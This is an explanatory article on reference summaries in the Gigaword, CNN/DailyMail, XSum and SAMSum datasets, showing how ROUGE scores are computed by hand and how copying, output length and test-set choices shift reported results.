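# Reference summaries as evaluation targets: what scores on CNN/DailyMail, XSum, Gigaword and SAMSum measure

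## Reference summaries and how a score is computed from them

Automatic summarisation is the use of a computer program to shorten a text while keeping its main points. Research on it began in the 1950s, and much of it since has dealt with news. The programs have always been hard to grade, because a text has no single correct summary and paying people to read and rate thousands of outputs is slow and expensive. So researchers have mostly found or commissioned a summary written by a person, and given a program's summary a high score if it resembles that one.

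A summarisation dataset is a list of pairs. Each pair contains a source, which is the text to summarise (such as an article, a sentence or a chat), and a reference, which is the human-written summary stored with it. Researchers split the pairs into a training set for the system to learn from, a small validation set for choosing settings, and a test set held back for evaluation. To evaluate a system, they run it on every source in the test set, compare each system summary with its reference, and average the results to get the number reported in a paper's results table.

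Much of this work uses four English datasets. The references in Gigaword are news agency headlines, those in CNN/DailyMail are bullet points from two news websites, and those in XSum are the opening sentences of BBC articles. In SAMSum they are summaries of invented chats, which Samsung's research institute in Poland commissioned. Only the SAMSum writers knew they were producing references; the others were writing headlines, points for website readers to skim, or openings to articles. A score on these datasets therefore measures how closely a program's wording matches what these people wrote. A close match may or may not mean that the program summarises well, and the answer may differ between the four datasets.

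An extractive summary consists of material copied from the source, while an abstractive one may use new wording. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) mostly uses "extractive" to mean copying whole sentences. *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization* (Rush, Chopra and Weston, 2015) gives a precise definition in terms of single words. To produce a summary of N words, an extractive system picks N positions in the source and outputs the words found there, in whatever order scores best. A compression system does the same but must keep the words in source order, so it effectively deletes the rest. An abstractive system may use any word in its vocabulary at any of the N positions. The paper also notes that the literature uses these terms inconsistently, and that some systems their developers call abstractive would count as extractive under this definition.

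### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin published the standard scoring program, ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), in 2004. Twenty years later it was still the most common choice in summarisation papers at the field's main conference. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) sorts metrics partly by their inputs and places ROUGE among the similarity-based metrics, which use only the system summary and one or a few references, not the source. BERTScore, a popular alternative, has the same inputs but compares numerical representations of words, so synonyms can match. Other families of metrics use the source. Some run a model that tests whether the source supports the summary, some put the same question to both texts and compare the answers, and some have a large language model grade the summary.

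An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a text of k words has k − n + 1 of them. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the system summary and the reference have in common, and ROUGE-2 counts the word pairs. In both cases the arithmetic is:

matches = Σ min(count of g in the system summary, count of g in the reference), summed over every distinct n-gram g

precision = matches ÷ number of n-grams in the system summary

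recall = matches ÷ number of n-grams in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The minimum in the first line stops a program from gaining matches by repeating a word more often than the reference does. F1 simplifies to twice the number of matches divided by the total number of n-grams in the two texts, which is the quickest way to calculate it by hand.

ROUGE-L replaces the matches with the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

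precision = LCS ÷ number of words in the system summary

recall = LCS ÷ number of words in the reference

F1 is then computed as before. For summaries of several sentences, Lin's program has a variant that takes each reference sentence in turn and pools the words that match anywhere in the system summary. Some later packages treat the whole summary as one string, so they give different ROUGE-L scores.

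Recall alone favours long summaries, because adding words can raise it but never lower it. To prevent this, the organisers of the evaluation for which Lin wrote the program cut every summary off at 75 characters and gave no bonus for shorter ones. Where no such cap applies, papers report F1. They usually multiply scores by 100, so an F1 of 0.27 appears as 27.

### Two headlines scored by hand

Rush and colleagues trained a neural network, ABS, to write a headline from the first sentence of a news agency report. A second version, ABS+, has extra settings that let it copy more from the source. Their paper prints some outputs beside the real headlines, in lower case, and two of the sources are used here to show how the scores are calculated. The scores below are F1 without stemming unless stemming is mentioned.

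In one source sentence, thousands of Kashmiris attend a rally to welcome back a hardline separatist leader after cancer treatment in Mumbai. The reference is the agency's headline, "thousands attend rally for kashmir hardliner". ABS produced "thousands rally in support of hardline kashmiri separatist leader", a fair account of the event. The output has nine words and the reference has six, and they share "thousands" and "rally". ROUGE-1 precision is therefore 2/9, recall is 2/6, and F1 is 4/15, or about 0.27. ROUGE-2 is zero because none of the output's eight pairs of adjacent words appears in the reference. ROUGE-L is also about 0.27 because the shared words appear in the same order in both.

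Exact matching gives the output no credit for "hardline" against "hardliner", or for "kashmiri" against "kashmir". Many papers therefore apply stemming, which strips word endings before the comparison. The usual tool, the Porter stemmer, reduces both "hardline" and "hardliner" to "hardlin", which adds a third match. For both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, precision rises to 3/9, recall to 3/6, and F1 to 0.40. ROUGE-2 stays at zero. "Kashmiri" and "kashmir" still don't match because the stemmer has no rule for removing the final "i".

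ABS+ turned the same sentence into "thousands of kashmiris rally to welcome back cancer treatment". This is nonsense, but like the sensible headline it has nine words and contains "thousands" and "rally", and without stemming the two get identical scores on all three measures. With stemming, the sensible headline scores higher, but only because of one suffix.

The other source reports that the White House warned Iran of possible new sanctions after the UN nuclear watchdog found that Tehran had begun sensitive nuclear work. The reference is "us warns iran of step backward on nuclear issue". ABS wrote "iran warns of possible new sanctions on nuclear work", which attributes the warning to the wrong country. Both texts have nine words, and they share "iran", "warns", "of", "on" and "nuclear". Precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 5/9, about 0.56, which is twice the score of the correct Kashmir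 headline. Swapping "iran" and "warns" doesn't affect ROUGE-1. It reduces the ROUGE-L match by one word, leaving a longest common subsequence of four words and a score of 0.44. ROUGE-2 is much lower, about 0.13, because only one of the eight word pairs, "on nuclear", matches.

ABS+ produced a slightly more accurate headline, "un nuclear watchdog warns iran of possible new sanctions". It correctly has Iran receiving the warning, but from the UN watchdog instead of the White House. It scores lower than the headline that had Iran giving the warning on ROUGE-1 (0.44) and ROUGE-L (0.33), but higher on ROUGE-2 (0.25). The headline "white house threatens tehran with fresh sanctions" would have been accurate but scored zero on all three metrics.

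Overlap scores are least reliable on single pairs. Papers report averages over hundreds or thousands of pairs, where lucky and unlucky overlaps partly cancel, so a handful of headlines cannot show whether the averages rank systems correctly. But averaging does not remove errors that affect some systems more than others, and a system that habitually rewords will lose on pair after pair. Rush and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. In their Gigaword test, 85.4% of the words in ABS headlines came from the source, against 91.5% for ABS+, and ABS+ had the higher ROUGE. They remark that the bias towards keeping input words is useful for the metric. When they barred the network from using any word outside the source, its ROUGE-1 on their development data fell only from 28.48 to 27.89.

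### Measures of how a reference relates to its source

The more a reference summary copies from the source text, the more a system raises its ROUGE score by copying too, so a score means little unless we know something about the references. Researchers describe references in several ways.

The simplest comparison is with a lead baseline, which copies the start of the source: the first three sentences for CNN/DailyMail in See and colleagues' version, the first sentence for XSum, and the first 75 characters for a headline task. This is often hard to beat because news reports put the main facts first, but its score also depends heavily on the references. For *Newsroom*, Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) collected 1.3 million articles with the short descriptions that 38 publishers had written for search engines and social media, and sorted the pairs by how much each description copied from its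 article. Copying the first three sentences gave a ROUGE-1 of 53.05 on the most extractive group, 25.15 on the mixed group and 13.69 on the most abstractive. A system that scores 30 on one dataset and 40 on another may therefore well have produced better summaries on the first.

The lead baseline is also a check on the scoring. It involves no training or randomness, so everyone who runs it on the CNN/DailyMail test set should get the same score. See and colleagues report a ROUGE-1 of 40.34. Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues (2019), in *SAMSum Corpus*, report 40.24, and Grusky and colleagues report 38.64. The highest and lowest of these differ by 1.7 points, more than some of the gains that papers have claimed as progress. See and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of at most ±0.25 points for their scores, so sampling error hardly explains the gap. It more likely comes from differences in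 how each team split the text into words, whether it applied stemming, and which software package it used.

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, build an extractive oracle by choosing the source sentence or sentences that give the highest ROUGE against the reference. No real system could do this, because it would not have the reference. The oracle's score is a ceiling for any method that copies whole sentences, and the gap between the lead baseline and the oracle is the most such a method could improve on that baseline.

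An extractive oracle sets a ceiling on ROUGE but not on quality. Grusky and colleagues built a finer-grained oracle that strings together every phrase the reference shares with the source, in reference order. On the Newsroom test set it reached a ROUGE-1 of 88.46, compared with 30.49 for the lead baseline. They then had human raters score summaries of 60 articles, with three raters per summary. The raters gave the oracle an average of 2.91 for informativeness and the lead baseline 3.98, and most of the real systems also scored higher than the oracle overall.

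Novel n-grams measure the opposite of copying:

share of novel n-grams = n-grams of the summary that do not occur in the source ÷ all n-grams of the summary

In "thousands attend rally for kashmir hardliner", four of the six words are novel, and so are all five word pairs. The share of novel n-grams nearly always rises with n, because a longer run of words is less likely to appear intact in the source. For a collection of *New York Times* articles with librarians' summaries, Narayan and colleagues found 23% novel words, 56% novel pairs and 80% novel four-word runs. The measure is crude because it treats all novel words alike. "Attend" counts as novel because the source has "attended", and "hardliner" because it has "hardline", but a name or fact missing from the source also counts. A high share of novel words can therefore mean inflection, paraphrase, or information from outside the source.

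Grusky and colleagues added three measures, now in wide use. Write A for the source and S for the summary, with |A| and |S| for their lengths in words. Their procedure starts at the first word of the summary and looks for the longest run from that point that also occurs in the source. It marks the run as an extractive fragment, jumps past it and repeats, skipping any word that the source does not contain. With F for the resulting set of fragments and |f| for the length of a fragment f:

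coverage = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ |f|, summed over all f in F

density = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ |f|², summed over all f in F

compression = |A| ÷ |S|

Coverage is the share of summary words that lie in some copied fragment. Density is the average length of the fragment each summary word belongs to, counting zero for words outside any fragment. This equals the sum of the squared fragment lengths divided by the length of the summary, so a long copied run raises density more than the same number of scattered single words. Grusky and colleagues give the example of a ten-word summary with one fragment of three words and one of four, which has a coverage of 7/10 and a density of (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5.

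In the Kashmir example, the agency's own headline shares only two isolated words with its source, so its coverage and density are both 0.33. The sensible ABS output has a coverage of 0.78 and a density of 1.0. The nonsensical ABS+ output consists entirely of copied runs ("thousands of kashmiris", "rally to welcome back" and "cancer treatment"), so its coverage is 1.0 and its density is 29/9, about 3.2. A summary can therefore be made up of phrases from the source and still contain a claim that the source does not. Density also depends on length, because it cannot exceed the number of words in the summary. An eight-word headline copied outright has a density of 8 and a fifty-word summary copied outright has a density of 50, so comparisons across datasets need to allow for length.

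### From commissioned references to found ones

Before the web datasets, people were hired to write reference summaries. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a yearly evaluation, the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), initially funded in part by the defence research agency DARPA. DUC ran from 2001 to 2007, according to NIST's web page *Document Understanding Conferences* (2002, updated later), and then became a track of another NIST event, the Text Analysis Conference.

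Harman and Over's *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation* describes how DUC evaluated summaries before ROUGE. For the first round, ten retired information analysts each picked six sets of about ten documents. They wrote a 100-word summary of every document, and summaries of each whole set at 400, 200, 100 and 50 words. The same analysts then judged the systems' summaries. For each unit of a human summary, roughly a clause, a judge marked how much of its content the system summary expressed, on a scale from none to all. Because the judge compared meanings, a paraphrase could get full marks. ROUGE replaced this manual comparison in 2004 because it needed no judges.

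The organisers knew that different analysts would summarise the same set differently. To measure how much, they had two more people summarise each set independently for the first test. In a sample of 20 sets, the two extra 50-word summaries shared on average 15% of their combined vocabulary, and they had at least one three-word run in common in only six sets. Harman and Over call the figures surprisingly low and print some of the summaries to explain them. Two analysts covering the Exxon Valdez oil spill told much the same story with different details; one wrote 8.4 million gallons of oil, the other 11.3 million. For a set about crashes of US military aircraft, one analyst commented generally on how often such crashes happen and how the press covers them, while another listed aircraft types and years.

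DUC collected several references per text. By 2004 its headline task had 500 news articles with four references each, written by eight people who each covered half of the articles. ROUGE was designed to compare a system summary with every reference and keep either the average or the best result, so a good choice of words has four chances to match instead of one. Rush and colleagues scored the human summarisers against one another on this test and got a ROUGE-1 of 29.21 and a ROUGE-2 of 8.38. Their own system, ABS+, came close to the human scores with 28.18 and 8.49, but after reading its output they described it as far from human performance.

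Data on this scale was too small to train neural networks, which need an enormous number of reference words. A network of this type learns by adjusting its internal values, often tens of millions of them, to raise the probability it assigns to each word of the reference, given the source and the words before it. The ten analysts of 2001 wrote about 600 single-document summaries, or about 60,000 words. Rush and colleagues trained on roughly four million headlines, or 31 million words. Commissioning that many was impractical, so researchers looked for published text that already came with something like a summary. They first used headlines, then the bullet points on news websites, then the sentence that introduces an article. Grusky and colleagues observe that such solutions increase the scale of the data but make it less representative of the actual problem of summarising.

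The change had two side effects that drew less attention at the time. First, each source now had only one reference, because a newspaper prints one headline per article, whereas ROUGE was meant to use several. Second, training and test pairs now came from the same publisher, so a system could learn the habits of that publisher's writers along with the task and score higher for reproducing them. DUC had largely avoided this because its references followed a common brief, and systems trained on headlines had not seen references of that kind. SAMSum, the latest of the four datasets, went back to commissioning summaries. This was possible because chats are short and about 16,000 of them were by then enough to be useful, but each chat still has only one reference.

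The table compares the four datasets, using sizes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), *Momentum Calibration for Text Generation*. The average lengths for the three news datasets are training-set counts from Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, which measured all three together. See and colleagues report larger averages for CNN/DailyMail (781 and 56), as do Narayan and colleagues for XSum (431 and 23), probably because they count punctuation marks as words. Compression, the source length divided by the reference length, is about 4 for Gigaword, 14 for CNN/DailyMail and 18 for XSum. For SAMSum, the table gives the number of utterances in a chat, from Gliwa and colleagues, and the usual length of a summary in sentences, from *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024). A single matching word changes the score more when the reference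 is short. It adds 12.5 points of ROUGE-1 recall for an eight-word headline and about two for a 51-word set of bullet points.

| Dataset | Who wrote the reference | For what purpose | Average length, source → reference | Pairs: training / validation / test | References per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | News agency staff | To title a report (the source is the report's first sentence) | 31 → 8 words | 3,803,957 / 189,651 / 1,951 | 1 |
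| CNN/DailyMail | Staff of the two news websites | To give readers the highlights as bullet points | 691 → 51 words | 287,227 / 13,368 / 11,490 | 1 |
| XSum | BBC journalists, typically the article's author | To introduce the article | 374 → 21 words | 204,045 / 11,332 / 11,334 | 1 |
| SAMSum | Language experts working for Samsung | To serve as the reference | 3–30 utterances → 1–3 sentences | 14,732 / 818 / 819 | 1 |

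## Gigaword: news agency headlines as references

Gigaword began as an archive of about 9.5 million articles that news agencies published over roughly two decades. Rush and colleagues turned it into a summarisation dataset in 2015 by pairing first sentences with headlines, and summarisation papers now usually use the name to mean those pairs.

Many such pairs are useless. Krantz and Kalita (2018) point out in *Abstractive Summarization Using Attentive Neural Techniques* that some articles open with a question that has little to do with the headline. Rush and colleagues therefore dropped a pair if its headline and sentence shared no words except stop words (very common ones such as "the" and "of"), or if the headline contained a byline, other editing marks, a colon or a question mark. They also left out every article from the period of the DUC test, so that no system could train on the test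 stories. About four million pairs remained.

A script then split the text into words, lowercased it, and replaced every digit with # and every word that occurred fewer than five times with the placeholder UNK. This left about 110,000 distinct words in the sources and 69,000 in the headlines. Limiting the vocabulary kept computation manageable, because the network computes a probability for every candidate word each time it writes one. A typical result, from Rush, Chopra and Weston's code release page, is "australian stocks close down #.# percent".

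After masking, a fall of 0.2% and a fall of 9.8% look the same. In one test source, the death toll from a school collapse in Haiti rises to ## after rescuers find a classroom with ## dead students. A system can put either number in its headline, and choosing the wrong one would not change its ROUGE score or be visible to a human reader.

### What headline writers put into the reference

A news agency sells its reports to newspapers and broadcasters, whose editors use the headlines to decide which reports to open. The headline appears directly above the first sentence, so it doesn't have to repeat that sentence and can include facts from later in the report. *Abstractive Sentence Summarization with Attentive Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chopra, Auli and Rush, 2016) gives an example in which the first sentence describes Colin Powell keeping a meaningful silence at the White House. The headline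 is "in meeting with former officials bush defends iraq policy", which shares only the word "in" with that sentence. Headlines like this contain facts that a system cannot get from the first sentence, which is its only source.

Agency headlines can also include text unrelated to the news. One reference in the test set reads "european mediterranean ministers gather for landmark conference by julie bradford", where the last three words are the reporter's byline. A system that wrote the other seven words exactly would get a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.82. The actual output of ABS+, "mediterranean neighbors gather under heavy security for unprecedented conference", gets an F1 of 0.42 against the full reference and would get 0.50 without the byline.

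Section labels have a similar effect. For "tennis: davydenko pulls out of sydney with injury", the ABS headline contained every word of the reference except "tennis", so its F1 was 0.82 instead of the 0.88 it would have scored without the label. Other references end with an attribution, such as ": official" or ": report". Occasionally the extra words raise the score. The reference "rugby union: racist taunts mar hong kong sevens: report" has both a label and an attribution, and ABS wrote "south african fans hurl racist taunts at rugby sevens". This output scores 0.44 because "rugby" matches the label, and would score 0.40 if the reference had neither addition.

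The filters should have removed all of these headlines, but Rush and colleagues applied them only to the training and validation pairs, according to *Structure-Infused Copy Mechanisms for Abstractive Summarization* (Song, Zhao and Liu, 2018). Other evidence fits this. The original test set included pairs with no headline, which the filters would have removed because an empty headline shares no words with its source. Test headlines also average 8.8 words and training headlines 8.3, according to *Faithful to the Original* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2017). So systems learn from headlines that mostly lack labels and bylines, and then lose points for leaving these out. The loss probably affects most systems to a similar degree, in which case it lowers their scores without changing the ranking much.

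Many headlines are also formulaic. Cao and colleagues found a recurring template in which a country's share prices open or close some percentage higher or lower. Rush and colleagues included a baseline that finds the training article most similar to the source and reuses its headline. It got a ROUGE-1 of 16.91, more than half the score of their own system. Some of the reused headlines may come from earlier reports on the same event, but stock phrasing surely accounts for part of the score.

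### How far copying pays

The table shows the ROUGE-1 scores that Rush and colleagues reported on the original test set, and the share of each system's words that also occur in the source.

| System | How it produces a headline | ROUGE-1 | Words found in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR | Reuses the headline of the most similar training article | 16.91 | 29.2% |
| COMPRESS | Deletes words, guided by grammar and a model of headline language | 19.63 | 100% |
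| Prefix | Copies the first 75 characters | 23.14 | 100% |
| MOSES+ | Translates the sentence into a headline with statistical translation software | 28.77 | 70.5% |
| ABS | Neural network | 30.88 | 85.4% |
| ABS+ | The same network, with settings that favour copying | 31.00 | 91.5% |
| Agency headlines | Written by journalists | – | 45.6% |

Simply copying the first 75 characters gets three-quarters of the ABS+ score, because headline words cluster near the start of the sentence. In the training data, a headline and its source share 4.6 distinct words on average, 2.6 of them in the first 75 characters. The copied text is also longer than the systems' headlines, which helps because the scores in the table are recall. Seventy-five characters is about twelve words, whereas Rush and colleagues tuned the systems to write headlines of average length, about eight words.

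ABS+ copies twice as large a share of its words as the journalists do, but the next systems copied less and scored higher. ABS+ took 92% of its words from the source and reached an F1 of 29.76. Chopra and colleagues replaced part of the ABS design with a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word and carries information forward. Their system, RAS-Elman, copied 74% of its words and scored 33.78. *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, by Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), reports a system that copied 75% and scored 32.67. A better network can apparently copy less and still gain, because more of its own words are the ones a journalist would choose. These systems still copy far more than journalists do. When a system cannot predict which new word the headline will contain, a word from the source is usually more likely to match.

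Schumann, Mou and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction*, calculate the highest score a system could reach by only copying words from the source. Since 45% of the words in a headline occur in the source, they put this ceiling at 45 points of ROUGE-1 F1, above the 39 that the best trained system had reached by then. This assumes that the output is as long as the headline. The ceiling is higher if the length can vary, because an output containing only the matching words would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 45%, for an F1 of about 62.

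The 45% figure is less certain than its repetition in several papers suggests. Headlines average 8.3 words, 4.6 of them shared, which would put the figure at about 55%, and *GameWikiSum* (2020) lists a single-word recall of 78.7 for Gigaword. Differences in counting, such as whether a repeated word counts once or twice, could explain a few points, but probably not a gap of more than thirty.

### One system, several scores

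Rush and colleagues, who introduced ABS+, reported a ROUGE-1 of 31.00 for it. Nallapati and colleagues report 29.78, and Chopra and colleagues report 29.76. Chopra and colleagues explain that these scores are lower because Rush and colleagues reported recall, while the later papers report F1. Chopra and colleagues also removed the pairs with empty headlines, which cut the test set from 2,000 pairs to the 1,951 that most papers now use.

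Every system scores zero on an empty headline, because the reference has no words to match. Removing 49 of these zeros from 2,000 scores would raise an average of 31.00 to about 31.8, so the switch from recall to F1 must have lowered it by about two points. F1 is lower than recall when outputs tend to be longer than the references. On the code page for ABS, for example, the prefix baseline gets a recall of 17.8 and an F1 of 16.5 on the DUC 2003 test. The prefix baseline's 23.14 on Gigaword is also recall, so it shouldn't be compared with F1 scores from later papers.

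Scores also depend on which test pairs are used. Nallapati and colleagues drew their own random sample of 2,000 pairs and also obtained the one that Rush and colleagues had used. Their system words-lvt2k-1sent scored 34.97 on their own sample and 32.67 on the shared one. Random samples differ somewhat by chance, but 2.3 points is a lot for samples of this size. Nallapati and colleagues' best system scored 36.40, but this can't be fairly compared with Chopra and colleagues' 33.78 because it was tested only on Nallapati and colleagues' own sample. It needed a second sentence and grammatical annotations that the shared test set lacked. The fair comparison is between 33.78 and the 35.30 that another of Nallapati and colleagues' systems scored on the shared set.

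Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Selective Encoding for Abstractive Sentence Summarization*, found a bigger gap between test samples. Because some sources in the shared test set consist of a single word, they drew and released 2,000 pairs of their own. Their system's ROUGE-2 was 17.54 on the shared set and 24.58 on the new one. This seven-point difference is larger than the difference between their system and ABS+ on the shared set (17.54 and 11.88). The most likely cause is that the shared set still contains the bad pairs that filtering removes elsewhere. But Nallapati and colleagues' ROUGE-2 differed by only 1.6 points between samples, and it is not clear why this gap was so much larger.

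Output length can shift a score just as much. Nallapati and colleagues preferred F1 to capped recall because the cap varies between datasets, and they thought F1 dealt with length because it can penalise extra words. Schumann and colleagues tested this by copying different numbers of opening words from each source. The usual baseline copies eight words, the length of an average headline. F1 peaked at about eighteen words, 4.2 points above that baseline.

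The formula for F1, twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two texts, shows why. An extra word adds one to the length and, if it matches, two to the numerator, so it raises F1 on average when its chance of matching is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.24, the break-even chance is 12%. Cao and colleagues found that about 12% of the words in a source sentence appear in its headline, so a weak system can add source words almost at random without lowering its score much. At an F1 of 0.36, the break-even chance rises to 18%, so padding is less likely to help.

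Schumann and colleagues found that earlier systems trained without headline pairs averaged between 9 and 15 words per output, and they recommend comparing only systems with outputs of similar length. Some later work does this. *Generating Multiple-Length Summaries via Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization* (2022), for example, groups systems by output length, with separate groups for about 8, 10 and 13 words and for half the length of the source.

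### The rules for DUC-2004

Papers that use Gigaword often also report a score on the DUC-2004 headline task, usually from a system trained on Gigaword. The two tests have different rules, although they look similar.

| | Gigaword | DUC-2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Test sources | 1,951 | 500 |
| References per source | One agency headline | Four summaries written for the test |
| Average reference length | 8.8 words | 10 to 12 words, depending on who counted |
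| Limit on output | None | 75 bytes (about 75 characters) |
| Usual score | F1 | Recall |

When a test caps summary length and scores recall, a system should always fill the space. Nallapati and colleagues stopped their system from ending a summary early and made it write exactly 30 words, although only the first dozen or so could count. Krantz and Kalita adjusted theirs to favour longer output. On Gigaword, a 30-word headline would lose heavily on precision. A system's scores on the two tests therefore reflect different behaviour as well as different formulas, so the difference between ABS+'s 29.8 on one and 28.2 on the other means little.

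The DUC references have no bylines or section labels, and they are closer to full sentences than Gigaword headlines are. One from the 2003 test, printed on the ABS code page, is "Evidence shows schizophrenia caused by gene abnormalities of Chromosome 1," whereas a Gigaword headline is more like "skorea announces tax cuts to stimulate economy". But DUC references, like Gigaword headlines, can include details missing from the input. Their writers summarised whole articles, while Rush and colleagues gave their systems only the first sentence, as did later papers. The first sentence of the schizophrenia article mentions gene abnormalities but no chromosome. Krantz and Kalita found that some references fit the first sentence poorly for this reason, but kept them because every system has the same disadvantage.

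Copying the first 75 characters of the article also does well here, with a ROUGE-1 of 22.43 compared with 25.12 for TOPIARY, the best system in the 2004 competition. The best human summariser scored 31.7 against the other humans' summaries.

### Summarisation or sentence compression?

Researchers disagree about whether shortening one sentence to eight words counts as summarisation. Zhou and colleagues treat abstractive sentence summarisation and sentence compression as the same task. Chopra and colleagues call the task relatively simple and compare it to translating English into English. On this view, the reporter has already done the hard part by putting the main news in the first sentence, and the system only has to trim it. In support of this, Nallapati and colleagues found that giving their system the second sentence as well raised ROUGE-1 from 34.97 to 35.73, but adding more sentences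 lowered the score, probably because the later ones had little to do with the headline.

Schumann and colleagues took the idea furthest, with a method that can only delete words. It starts with a random set of words from the source, kept in their original order, and repeatedly swaps a chosen word for an unchosen one. It keeps a swap if the result scores at least as well as before on a combined measure of fluency and similarity in meaning to the source. The method works without matched sentence-headline pairs, and it beat every earlier system trained without them.

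One argument for calling the task summarisation is that deleting words from the source cannot reproduce the headlines if more than half of their words don't appear in it. Rush and colleagues' system shortened "russian defense minister" to "russia" and "for combating" to "against", the kinds of change that human summarisers make. Zhou and colleagues, despite their view of the name, argue that the core of the task is selection, because a headline writer must find the important part and discard the rest, whereas a translator must keep everything.

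Both sides have a point, but they mean different things by selection. Gigaword tests whether a system can find the main event in a sentence, but not whether it can find the main points of an article, because the system is not given the full article.

Systems of the time had trouble even finding the main event. Song and colleagues give the example of an Alaska father who was too drunk to drive and had his 11-year-old son drive instead. The reference is "Drunk Alaska dad has 11 year old drive home". A neural system wrote "alaska father who was too drunk to drive", which has no main verb and leaves out the boy. Its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.35, about the average score of the best systems of 2016.

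## CNN/DailyMail: bullet-point highlights as references

A Gigaword system reads one sentence and writes a headline. In CNN/DailyMail, the source is a whole news article, and the reference usually has three or four sentences. The dataset began as a reading test for computers, and some of its oddities date from then.

### From reading test to summarisation dataset

Programs that answer questions about a text need many examples to learn from, and in 2015 the existing collections had only hundreds. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) found an easy source of examples on the websites of CNN and the Daily Mail, which print a few bullet points with each article. They collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail. They made about a million fill-in-the-blank questions by deleting one name at a time from the bullets. In one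 question, the missing name is Oisin Tymon, the producer who "will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson".

A program can sometimes fill such a blank without using the article. Hermann and colleagues mention Daily Mail headlines about a bra that helps beat "breast X" and fish oils that help fight "prostate X", where a program trained on the newspaper will predict "cancer". To prevent this, they used software to identify which expressions referred to the same person or thing, then replaced every name with a numbered marker. The numbers changed each time a program loaded the article. Clarkson might be entity 212 one time and entity 40 the next, so the program had to use the article to find the answer.

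Nallapati and colleagues wanted references longer than a headline, so in 2016 they changed DeepMind's script to keep all of an article's bullets in their original order. They treated each bullet as one sentence of the summary. They released the dataset with and without names, and used the anonymised version because it has a smaller vocabulary.

Anonymised summaries are strange to read. In one of Nallapati and colleagues' examples, the reference summary is that entity 5 will no longer direct the film entity 9 and that the movie is "currently set for 0000", because the script also turned digits into zeros. One of their systems produced a summary in which entity 5, the director, was still set for release in June. The markers don't show whether they stand for a person or a film, which may have made this mistake easier.

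See and colleagues went back to the original text in 2017, and most later papers use their version. Its scores are not comparable with those from the version that has markers in place of names. The first three sentences of each article get a ROUGE-1 of 39.2 with markers and 40.34 with names, and ROUGE-2 rises more, from 15.7 to 17.70. See and colleagues suspect that multi-word names cause the increase. "The United Nations" can give three matching words and two matching pairs when written out, but only one match as a marker. They therefore claimed an improvement of only about two points over Nallapati and colleagues' system, although the raw gap was about four. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018) reports scores on both versions for the same reason.

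The markers also contain the software's mistakes. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) checked 100 CNN questions by hand and found eight in which the software had mishandled an important name. In one, the article and the bullet have different markers for the same student fraternity, so a summary of the anonymised article could name the right group and still not match the reference.

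### What the bullets were for

The bullets appear at the top of the article page, according to *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (2016). Readers see them near the headline and before the story, so the bullets don't have to introduce anyone or follow on from each other. In one reference that See and colleagues print, the first bullet is about the "british no 1" winning a quarter-final in Miami, the second is about Andy Murray celebrating his 500th career win in the previous round, and the third is about the possible semi-final opponents of the "third seed". All three are about Murray, but without the story beside them they could be about three different players.

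Chen and colleagues describe each bullet as highlighting one aspect of the article. In their sample of 100 questions, a reader could answer 73 without combining information from several sentences, and two required combining it. The other 25 were ambiguous, very hard or spoiled by errors in the software that processed names. This suggests that a bullet often restates a single sentence of the article. The evidence is indirect, though, because the reader has to supply only the missing name, and the rest of the bullet could draw on other sentences.

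It is hard to predict which aspects the staff chose. See and colleagues found that the bullets sometimes form a self-contained summary and sometimes just present a few interesting details. The average article has 39 sentences, so there are many equally good ways to pick three or four details, and many ways to word them. One article reports that people smugglers offer migrants discounts for bringing more passengers. Its reference is "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". See and colleagues point out that "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would also be a valid summary but score zero.

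The scoring ignores how the sentences fit together. Nallapati and colleagues scored each bullet as a separate sentence, using the sentence-by-sentence variant of ROUGE-L, so sentence order doesn't affect ROUGE-L. It doesn't affect ROUGE-1 either, and it affects ROUGE-2 only through the few word pairs that span two sentences. A system could reverse the order of its sentences and score almost the same. It would also gain nothing by explaining how one event led to another, unless the bullets used the same words.

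### Two websites with different lead scores

Narayan and colleagues scored the CNN and Daily Mail portions of the dataset separately. Their lead baseline was the first three sentences of each CNN article and the first four of each Daily Mail article.

| | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Training articles | 90,266 | 196,961 |
| Test articles | 1,093 | 10,397 |
| Average reference length | 46 words | 55 words |
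| Novel words in the reference | 16.8% | 17.0% |
| Novel four-word runs in the reference | 80.4% | 80.3% |
| Lead baseline, ROUGE-1 / 2 / L | 29.15 / 11.13 / 25.95 | 40.68 / 18.36 / 37.25 |
| Extractive oracle, ROUGE-1 / 2 / L | 50.38 / 28.55 / 46.58 | 55.12 / 30.55 / 51.24 |

CNN and Daily Mail staff reuse the wording of their articles in their highlights to almost exactly the same degree. The oracle scores are also fairly close, so a system could do well on either site by copying the right sentences. But those sentences are less often at the start of the article on CNN than on the Daily Mail. The lead baseline is 21 points below the oracle on CNN and 14 points below on the Daily Mail.

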